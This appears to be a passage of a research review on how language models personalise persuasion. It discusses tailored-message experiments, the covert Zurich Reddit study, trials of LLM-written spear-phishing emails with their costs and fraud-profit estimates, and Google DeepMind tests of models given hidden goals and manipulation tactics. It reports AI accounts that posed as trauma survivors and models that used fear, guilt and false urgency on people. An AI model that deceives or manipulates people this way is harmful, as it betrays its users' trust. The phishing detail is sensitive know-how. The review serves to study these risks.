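The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information better than people did. In its estimates, personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive and humans less persuasive, but neither effect was statistically reliable. The humans also had to read the profile and write their arguments within the same few minutes.

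### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages tailored to personality and moral values instead of demographics. In the first study, the researchers asked GPT-3 for one iPhone advertisement aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another aimed at someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which they found more effective and took a personality test. The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the advertisement aimed at an extravert. The same pattern held for conscientiousness and openness to new experiences, but not for agreeableness.

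The team ran seven such studies with 1,788 participants, covering phones, trainers, exercise, climate policy and holidays. Of 33 tests, 30 gave results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most of them compared a message that matched the reader's personality with one that matched it less well or not at all. An extravert may prefer an advertisement written for extraverts because it appeals to them, or because the one written for introverts puts them off. In the second case, a generic advertisement might work just as well. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from most of their studies which explanation is right.

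*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has a similar limitation. Its authors measured how open to experience each of 1,244 participants was and used a language model to score ten real Facebook political advertisements for their appeal to open people. The mismatch for each pairing was the distance between the two standardised scores:

mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(advertisement's openness)|

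*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that participants found better-matched advertisements more persuasive. This again compares better matches with worse ones.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested all three kinds of message in one experiment. The researchers asked 8,587 Americans about ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. Most participants then read a 200-word message from GPT-4 on one of four political issues. Some messages were generic, some drew on between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, and some drew on attributes the reader didn't have. The table gives the persuasive effect of each kind in percentage points.

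| Issue | Generic message | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The NATO result shows why it matters whether a study includes a generic message. Messages based on the reader's real attributes beat messages based on false ones by 4.7 points, so personalisation would have seemed to work if the study had tested only those two versions. But the generic message beat both. It was also significantly better than the correctly personalised message on China. On average across the four issues, the difference between the generic and correctly personalised messages could be due to chance.

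Giving GPT-4 more facts did not reliably help either. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and no single attribute was more useful than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured the typical view of, say, older Democrats but written as if every older Democrat held it. A better model could get more out of the same profile if either of the last two explanations is right, but if the first is right, it would only write better generic messages.

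In a published letter, Teeny and Matz warned against concluding from this experiment that AI can't personalise effectively. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said they expected that personalisation might have an advantage with other models or methods.

Only the last of Matz and colleagues' studies compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. The researchers knew the personalities of 297 participants from earlier studies, and had ChatGPT write advertisements to suit the trait on which each person was furthest from average. People who first saw the personalised version were willing to pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5, which could be due to chance.

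Two things may explain why personalisation worked for Rome but not for politics. First, the generic Rome advertisement was easy to beat, because ChatGPT was told only to write a short advertisement for a weekend getaway there. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style strategically, even when they gave it no information about the reader. Second, a writer can truthfully offer one person museums in Rome and another nightclubs, but has less to choose from when promoting a pair of trainers or a set of sanctions.

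### Small sums and wrong profiles

People may rate a message highly without becoming willing to spend more. In one study by Matz and colleagues, each participant saw only one version of a phone advertisement and one version of a political speech. Participants whose version matched their personality or politics rated it as more effective, but they were not detectably more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

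*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two studies with 1,300 Americans in total. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a real but small sum, ten cents, between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, while others were written for people of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for people who differed from the participant on all four.

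In the first study, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they raised an average of 13.7% of the ten cents, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Since all six charities competed for the same ten cents, the difference shows which appeals people preferred, but not that personalising every appeal would increase total giving.

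It also isn't clear that the AI's personalisation was responsible. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, but the second had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. These new writers may have personalised more skilfully, although the analysis found no reliable difference between human and AI posts in how much personalisation raised donations. Participants in the second study rated the persuasiveness of the AI's posts on a seven-point scale, giving the correctly personalised ones an average of 4.93 and the generic ones 4.94.

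AI posts written for the wrong kind of person scored only 4.55. Human posts showed no such drop, perhaps because the writers relied less on the profile. This matters for anyone who infers a profile instead of asking for one, since some of the inferences will be wrong. Suppose a correct profile makes a message *G* points more persuasive than a generic one, and a wrong profile makes it *L* points less persuasive. Personalising is then better on average only if

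share of correct profiles > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a correct profile raises persuasion by one point and a wrong one lowers it by three, personalisation helps on average only when more than 75% of profiles are correct. Models guessed gender correctly about 78% of the time in two of the studies of online profiles, which would barely be enough. If correct personalisation adds nothing, as in the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, no level of accuracy is enough. However, Caffier and colleagues' wrong profiles were wrong about everything, so a profile with one mistake would probably reduce persuasion less.

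*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by a model with ones written by human experts. In the first study, 400 people saw ads tailored to a particular personality trait and preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, practically a tie. Both versions were personalised, so the result suggests that a model can write targeted ads about as well as a human expert, but it doesn't show whether targeting makes ads more persuasive. In the second study, 800 people saw ads that used broad appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, and preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time.

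### Demographics, personality and stated reasons

Age and party only roughly indicate what will persuade someone, and the person's own explanation of their opinion should be much more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both kinds of information in their 2025 experiments, using three methods. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the target's starting opinion rating and a written explanation of it. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, they gave all of this information to the model that picked the best of several draft replies.

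The average gain of 0.43 points had a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, so it is very unlikely to be zero, but it is small compared with the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. Salvi and colleagues' experiment was far too small to detect such a slight gain. The two findings are compatible, because the interval around that experiment's estimate includes both a small benefit and a very large one.

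Personal information may even make a model less persuasive. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each target's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and personality scores. The model then debated topics such as space tourism with the target. Targets moved towards the model's side in 34% of the personalised debates and 43% of those without personalisation. With only 33 participants, each figure has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the experiment can't show that personalisation made the model less persuasive.

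The transcripts suggest how personal information could make a model less persuasive. In the personalised debates, the model spent much of its reply sympathising with the target and restating their opinion, which left less room for facts and arguments. Matz and colleagues had a related problem when they gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile. It wrote one sentence for each trait instead of combining the traits into a single appeal, so they used only the most distinctive trait.

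Timm and colleagues got their best result, 51%, from a version in which one copy of the model discussed the target's traits, a second invented suitable statistics and a third wrote the reply. They think the discussion helped the model focus on one or two relevant traits. But this version also used invented statistics and had more steps to plan its reply, so the improvement may have had little to do with the profile. Newer models may also be better at ignoring irrelevant details without such a discussion.

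*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested a much fuller profile. In it, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model had a summary of a long questionnaire about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. For a second, it had summaries of their earlier conversations. For the third, it had no personal information beyond what they said that day.

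People in the questionnaire and memory groups noticed the personalisation but did not feel closer to the model than the third group. They were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. After the first conversation, they were less willing than the third group to follow the model's advice, by 0.39 points in the questionnaire group and 0.34 in the memory group. The questionnaire group's willingness gradually rose to the third group's level.

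The researchers suggest that advice may seem intrusive when a model has too much information about a person too soon. That can't fully explain the memory group's results, because on the first day the model had no earlier conversations to draw on. It had been instructed to personalise its replies, which the researchers note may explain the difference. The study is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because it measured how people responded to advice, not whether a model could persuade them of a position chosen in advance.

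Signals from the body, unlike questionnaire answers, can change from one reply to the next. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the model secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved towards the model's side in 53% of conversations with this data and 26% of those without it.

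But only the version with the data was told to work out how the participant was feeling and adjust its tone. That version also asked fewer questions, so the difference may come from a more assertive style. This small study is a reason to test live signals again, with the same instructions in both versions.

### What a conversation reveals without a profile

Suppose a model is arguing for a ban on cars in a city centre. The target's profile lists him as 58, self-employed and conservative. He probably dislikes government interference, so the model prepares to talk about personal freedom. Then he writes, "I'm a plumber. How am I supposed to take a boiler on the bus?" The profile now adds very little, because a model without it can also respond to his actual objection by explaining that tradespeople would get permits.

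In a conversation, a profile is useful only for what it adds to the target's own words. People who disagree usually say why, and the model can answer that reason directly. It can also ask questions or drop an argument that isn't working. Even without a profile, the model fits its arguments to the target from the first reply onwards, although researchers often call this version "non-personalised".

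Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results are consistent with this. A conversation's advantage over a single written message was about 3 points, seven to eight times the gain from personal information. Adapting to the target explains only part of that advantage, because a conversation also gives the model room for many more arguments than a 200-word message does.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages, personalised messages and interactive chats on controversial American political issues. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), all of them moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalisation nor conversation did better than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, who did find a benefit from conversation, ran much larger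 experiments with newer models, so their results are probably a better guide to what conversation adds now. The two teams broadly agree on personalisation. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that Lin and colleagues also detected no gain from personalising their election conversations.

Salvi and colleagues' debates were conversations too, but they may have been unusually favourable to personalisation. Participants had to argue a randomly chosen side, so their messages revealed little about what they believed, and a profile could fill that gap. The researchers also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. A profile may help more under that limit, because a model with room for 20 claims may hit on one that matters to the target without it. Salvi and colleagues found that the personal data didn't noticeably change GPT-4's writing style, and suspect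 that it changed which issues GPT-4 raised.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by independently varying whether the model sees a profile, how much it can write, and whether targets argue for their real opinion. If the explanation is right, the profile should help most when messages are short and targets reveal little.

A chatbot that remembers its users could also build a profile of them over time. In *Tailored to you*, people revealed more about themselves each day, and the amount they revealed rose faster when the model remembered earlier conversations, although participants did not report sharing more. The model accepted whatever they volunteered, but a persuader could steer the conversation towards the facts it needed.

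All of this depends on the target replying. A fraudulent email has to work before any conversation starts, and someone posting in an online forum may get only one comment to persuade a reader. In both cases, the persuader may have to rely entirely on what it can find out about the target beforehand.

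## Experiments that use people's real online traces

A few research teams have tested one-off messages based on information that real people had left online. One team ran AI accounts that argued with strangers on Reddit. Others sent phishing emails with harmless links.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum that OpenAI had used for its persuasion tests. People who post an opinion there award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider it. None of the forum's nearly four million members knew about the experiment while it was running.

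*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, describes three kinds of reply, which software randomly assigned to new posts. For generic replies, the models were given only the post. For personalised replies, a model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the team trained GPT-4o on earlier comments that had won deltas, to make it write like a successful member of the forum. Each time, the software drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best.

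| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The test of whether the profiles helped is the comparison with generic replies, which did only 1.2 percentage points worse than personalised ones. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported the personalised replies' 18% success rate under a heading about the superior persuasive power of personalised AI. The analysis covers 478 posts. If these were evenly divided between the three kinds of reply, about 29 personalised replies won a delta, compared with 27 generic ones. A rough confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 points in favour of generic replies to 10 points in favour of personalised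 ones. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the profiles helped, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit.

The gap between the AI accounts and human users is far too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret because the human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts. The team tried to allow for this by looking at individual users. Generic AI replies did better than about 96% of experienced members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, so lack of effort probably does not explain the whole gap.

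The AI accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. An invented life story can be very persuasive on a forum where nobody can check it, and most human members presumably don't make one up. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from deception rather than better arguments.

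In the Zurich experiment, training on successful comments seems to have made replies less persuasive. The choice of models may also explain this result, because the trained version used only GPT-4o, while the other two kinds of reply also used models from Anthropic and Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues also gained very little by having a model imitate persuasive conversations.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis excludes the 583 that were later deleted. The Decoder counted 137 deltas from all 1,783 comments, while the published rates imply only about 70 deltas among the remaining 478 posts. This exclusion matters less for the comparison between personalised and generic replies, because post authors had little reason to delete their posts more often after one kind than the other.

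### Objections and the fate of the paper

When the researchers disclosed the experiment in April 2025, the forum's moderators told members it was unauthorised. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and made what 404 Media described as "formal legal demands". Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the company was threatening to sue.

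The members had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics from their old comments. Some also read invented accounts of trauma. In one, a supposed male rape victim played down the effects of his assault, and real survivors may have believed he was a survivor too. According to the abstract, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before it was posted, so someone must have considered these stories acceptable.

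The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers argued that most earlier experiments used paid participants who knew they were being observed and may not react as people do in ordinary life. They also said the findings would help platforms defend themselves against manipulation. The Decoder reports that the ethics committee also thought the data important, but that the team decided not to publish. That decision removed much of the benefit meant to justify deceiving people, because outsiders can't examine how often the accounts lied or whether the lies won the deltas.

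### Phishing emails to 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports another experiment on people who had not volunteered. But this one was part of a phishing-awareness programme that the German university TU Braunschweig already ran for its staff. The university warned employees a week before the first emails and told them when the exercise was over. The researchers recorded clicks anonymously, so no one could get into trouble for clicking, but nobody could have their own data removed either.

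The team searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741. For 3,310 of these people, language models summarised the search results and wrote a personal email. The models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware. For another 100 people, chosen at random, a senior security researcher did the same job by hand, with five minutes to read and two minutes to write each email. Everyone else, including 600 randomly chosen people with public information, received one of two generic emails.

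The generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, the model's personalised emails from 10.0%, and the human's personalised emails from 24.2%. The paper summarises these results with several ratios that are easy to confuse:

| Reported result | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Personalisation "almost triples" the click rate | The model's personalised emails (10.0%) with generic emails (3.7% for the model-written one, 3.9% for both) |
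| 2.74 times the click rate | All personalised emails, including those written by the human (10.8%), with all generic emails (3.9%) |
| 2.4 times the click rate | The human's personalised emails (24.2%) with the model's (10.0%) |

The 2.4 ratio therefore doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation. It also compares the human's rate as a share of emails delivered (24.2%) with the model's rate as a share of emails sent (10.0%). Among delivered emails, the model's rate was 10.4% and the human's was 2.3 times as high.

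The other two ratios have a more serious problem, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who could not have received a personalised one. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails delivered to them, while staff with public information clicked on 5.9%, so some of the apparent benefit of personalisation comes from comparing different people. Among staff with public information, the model's personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval is 1.25 to 2.5, so there was probably a real benefit, but it was well short of triple.

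Even 1.8 may overstate what the personal facts contributed. The two generic emails were a standard password scam and a staff survey, while the personalised emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. A generic conference invitation might have worked better than the password scam. The Reddit experiment avoided this problem because its generic and personalised replies came from the same models and responded to the same kinds of posts.

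The warning probably made staff more careful than usual, but the university exempted the emails from its spam filter, which a real attacker could not arrange. The exemption may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails when the team tested it.

### When more information didn't help

Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups by how much the model had written about them. Longer profiles produced less effective emails, the opposite of what they had expected. The generic rates in this table combine the results for both generic emails.

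| Length of profile | Clicked on a personalised email | Clicked on a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Personalisation more than doubled the click rate among people with short profiles but made almost no difference among those with long ones. The click rates for generic emails are imprecise because each is based on only 10 to 12 clicks. But the drop in the personalised rate from 12.7% to 6.3% is based on more than 1,000 emails per group, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

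The team suggests that a model repeats the facts when it has only a few, but paraphrases and drifts away from the person when it has many. The measurements support this only weakly. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of the words in a shorter one, a difference that hardly seems large enough to halve the number of clicks. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles include many senior academics, who often receive unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

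In a survey, phishing emails were more convincing when they included more information about the recipient. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight simulated phishing emails for each of them. The least personalised emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the worker's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level raised the average rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that the worker would choose to click by 28%, which compounds to roughly double the odds over three steps (1.28³ = 2.1).

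The workers knew the emails were fake and only reported what they would do, so these odds don't predict real clicks. But their comments suggest why the two studies disagree. Details that matched their work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers in this survey had supplied the facts themselves, whereas Czybik and colleagues' models had to extract facts from web pages and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. The more such a model writes about someone, the more likely it is to include a mistake that reveals the email is fake.

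### The tie between models and human experts

The most widely quoted phishing result is that AI is as good as human experts. It comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of four kinds of email:

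| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a human | 56% |

The AI tool used GPT-4o to search for public information and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails. Its profiles were accurate and useful 88% of the time, although the participants had given answers at sign-up that made them easier to find.

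With about 25 people per group, a tie is very weak evidence that AI and the human experts are equally effective. A rough interval for the difference in their click rates extends about 28 percentage points in either direction, so a trial of this size could easily have missed a true 20-point advantage for the experts.

The experts also wrote just one email, designed to appeal to students and researchers in many fields, and sent it to all 24 people in their group, so the result compares individually researched AI emails with a well-aimed mass email. A formatting error in 11 of the 24 copies turned a large block of text into a link, and eight of those 11 people clicked. Of the 13 who received the email as intended, five (38%) clicked. The groups are too small to tell whether the error caused the difference, but the error makes the 54% an even less reliable measure of human skill.

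The two trials disagree largely because their human experts worked differently. Czybik and colleagues' expert researched each target individually and clearly beat the model, while Heiding and colleagues' experts didn't try to personalise their email in that way. Heiding and colleagues also used two of the leading commercial systems of 2024, whereas Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few people who had agreed to it, it produced better profiles than the small models did.

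Czybik and colleagues aren't justified in treating their human result as an upper limit on what better models might achieve. Their expert had seven minutes per person, while Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to do the same work by hand. All 100 emails also came from this one expert, who may have been better or worse at the task than other experts.

The large difference in click rates is less surprising, because one group had volunteered to receive emails and the other consisted of employees who had just been warned about phishing. Even the volunteers' rates may understate how many people would click on an email after reading it. An earlier version of *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported that only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and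 some of the others may never have opened the email.

Heiding and colleagues see their result as a sign of rapid progress. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails based on rules devised by human experts. But between the two trials, the click rate for the human-expert emails fell by more than the rate for the AI emails rose, which suggests that the participants or the emails had changed as well. A fair test of progress would send old and new models' emails to the same group of people.

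None of these trials used a model newer than early 2025. Today's models can probably research targets and write phishing emails better, but the trials can't show whether they would beat a human who had researched the same target.

### Emails that never reached their targets

Sending deceptive emails to real people is ethically difficult, so some researchers only ask people to judge the emails. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues gave 2024 models tools to search and browse the web, then had them write phishing emails starting with only the target's email address. Models with these tools consistently did better than the same models without them.

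The paper's abstract describes the headline figure of 46.67% as an increase in the click rate, but the introduction describes it as the share of participants who clicked on the link. The introduction is probably right, because the study had 60 participants and 28 out of 60 is 46.67%. The participants were there to assess how authentic and credible the emails seemed, which is very different from coming across one in a busy inbox.

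Kim and colleagues also had the models write posts in the name of real computer science professors. They report that a language model judged up to 93.9% of the posts authentic, but this doesn't show that the professors' colleagues would have been fooled.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. The researchers estimate that 10 to 15 posts are enough to find most of the useful details about a person. Five models wrote nearly 18,000 emails, which were never sent to the account holders. Seventy other people rated a small sample of AI-written or real phishing emails, along with some harmless ones. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, the AI-written emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

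The same raters gave the harmless emails 3.11, so they found the fraudulent ones less suspicious. The harmless emails were real messages from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They may have looked odd to people today, and the raters had no connection with the senders.

A more important limitation is that the raters did not know the person each email was written for. Most emails used only one or two real details from the account, and the model invented most of the other names and places. A stranger could not spot an invented friend or event, but the target would notice immediately. The ratings show that the emails looked plausible to strangers, which is not enough for a spear-phishing attack.

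### What personalisation costs

Every study that reports a price puts it at a few cents per email or task. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that writing 1,000 personalised emails would cost $10, or one cent each. Kim and colleagues spent about two cents per task, Czybik and colleagues about three cents per email, and Heiding and colleagues about four. The later studies also had to pay for finding the information, so their higher figures don't show that prices are rising.

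Czybik and colleagues give two total costs for their emails. The first is $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each, made up of $20 for web searches and about $100 for 50 hours of computing. The second is $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each, with no breakdown. The first is more credible because it is itemised and matches the price per email they report. At that rate, the 3,310 emails they sent cost about $99.

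The cost per extra click depends on how many of these people would have clicked on a generic email. Of the 3,310 emails, 3,177 arrived and 330 got a click. At the 5.9% click rate for generic emails among staff with public information, about 186 would have got a click. Personalisation therefore produced about 144 extra clicks at roughly 70 cents each, or just over $1 each if the higher total cost is right. Because the benefit of personalisation is uncertain, the true figure could be from about 50 cents to a little over $2.

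The human expert needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, which produced about 18 more clicks than generic emails would have. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, each extra click cost about $22. At the global average of $2.25 an hour, it would cost about $1.40, not much more than with the model. But few people with these skills work for so little, and writing all 4,010 emails by hand would have taken one person almost 470 hours.

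### Whether fraud pays

Cheap personalisation is worrying because personalised attacks do disproportionate damage. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing accounts for only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. AI's effect is harder to find in crime statistics. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so language models can't explain the increase during most of that period.

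Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In their model, the expected profit on each email is

profit = *m* × *p* × *q* − *c*

Here *m* is the money gained from a successful attack, *p* is the share of recipients who click, *q* is the share of clicks that lead to a payment, and *c* is the cost of sending the email. The calculation uses $136 for *m*. The value of *c* is about 9 cents for a fraudster who earns the global average wage and spends one minute on each email. Building the system costs another $16,120.

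With the trial's 54% click rate and a *q* of 2.35%, the fraudster makes about $1.63 per email and recovers the cost of the system after 9,878 emails. With Czybik and colleagues' 10.4% click rate, the profit falls to about 24 cents per email and breaking even takes around 66,000 emails. At that lower click rate, the fraudster would lose a little money on every email if *q* were 0.6%, the lowest value Heiding and colleagues consider. The conclusion that AI makes mass spear phishing profitable depends heavily on whether real targets behave like the volunteers.

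It also depends on *q*, which nobody knows. Both trials stopped at the click, without testing whether people would enter a password or send money. Heiding and colleagues took their values from legitimate online marketing, where customers who click on an advertisement may be happy to buy something. People who click on a phishing link may be easier to exploit because they have already fallen for the first step, or they may become suspicious when the next page asks for their bank details.

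Payoffs also differ widely between kinds of fraud, which an average doesn't show. Some attackers want to get into an organisation's network and don't care whose account they use. If each recipient has the same independent chance *p* of clicking, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 recipients and Czybik and colleagues' 5.9% click rate for generic emails, that chance is more than 99%, so personalisation can barely raise it. With only 10 recipients, it is about 45% for generic emails, 67% for the model's personalised emails and 94% for the human's.

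Personalisation is therefore most useful to a fraudster who has to deceive a particular person, such as the employee who approves large payments. Half an hour of a skilled person's time costs little compared with what the fraudster could steal from such a target, so the savings from AI matter mainly for less valuable targets.

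## Manipulative tactics: how often models use them and whether they work

Phishing emails are deceptive from the start because they misstate who sent them. A chatbot can manipulate people less obviously, for instance by recommending a sponsored product while appearing impartial or by exaggerating the dangers of a policy. Several research teams have given models hidden goals like these and measured the effect on the people who talked with them.

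### Counting tactics in real conversations

In the largest of these projects, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, or read six cards that favoured one side. The policy experiments used real national questions, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, participants divided imaginary money between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects.

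The model always had the hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. The tactics version was also told to manipulate, while the goal-only version was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

A second language model then checked every reply in the policy conversations for the team's eight tactics, which include appeals to fear and guilt, maligning an outside group, sowing doubt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the tactics version and 8.8% from the goal-only version. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. The team had tested this counting method only on policy conversations, so it reports no rates for finance or health.

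These rates are per reply, and every conversation had at least five replies. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, 37% of five-reply conversations with the goal-only version would contain at least one tactic (1 − 0.912⁵), compared with 84% for the tactics version. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

The model had a hidden goal in every conversation with a human participant, so the human data can't show how much of the 8.8% comes from having one. The only evidence comes from conversations with simulated participants. The model used a tactic in 1.9% of replies there when it had no hidden goal and was just helping someone decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was also instructed to manipulate. The hidden goal therefore raised the rate nearly twelvefold in simulation, even though the model was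 still instructed not to deceive.

Some of the tactics in these counts may be ordinary arguments. Human raters disagreed with about 30% of the counting model's positive results on a set made up largely of borderline cases. Such cases can be hard to judge. For example, one card in the facial recognition experiment includes a warning about "documented cases of innocent people being jailed". A chatbot that makes the same point could be informing people or frightening them, depending on how much it exaggerates.

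### Results by domain

The table shows how many people "strengthened" (moved at least half of the remaining distance towards a side they didn't already oppose) or "flipped" (crossed the midpoint to a side they had opposed).

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
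| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had by far its largest effects in finance. It also made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy. After talking with the tactics version, 62% did so, as did 60% after talking with the goal-only version, compared with 52% of card readers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with technical details more than the cards did. If so, much of the finance result comes from explanation and would have occurred without manipulation.

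In the policy experiments, about 40% of people who talked with either version agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards instead. In the health experiments, neither version detectably changed what people did. About one in ten people in each group gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

In health, people who talked with the goal-only version were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The health cards were unusually persuasive, but that can explain only part of this result, because both versions were compared with the same cards and the tactics version did significantly better than the goal-only version on both measures of belief.

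Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health kept it close to the few facts in its instructions. Consistent with this, participants rated the goal-only version's knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in the health conversations, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in the health conversations. The supplements didn't exist, so the model couldn't have learned about them in training.

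Indian participants' results differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen their views. These comparisons are poor evidence that AI manipulation works better in one country than another, because they combine participants who read cards with those who talked to the model. The differences may only reflect how people in each country respond to surveys or to arguments in general.

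### Why more tactics did not bring much more success

In the policy conversations, the tactics version manipulated more than three times as often as the goal-only version but strengthened almost the same share of views (56% against 55%). A rough confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points in favour of the goal-only version to 6 in favour of the tactics version, so a large benefit from the extra tactics is unlikely on this measure.

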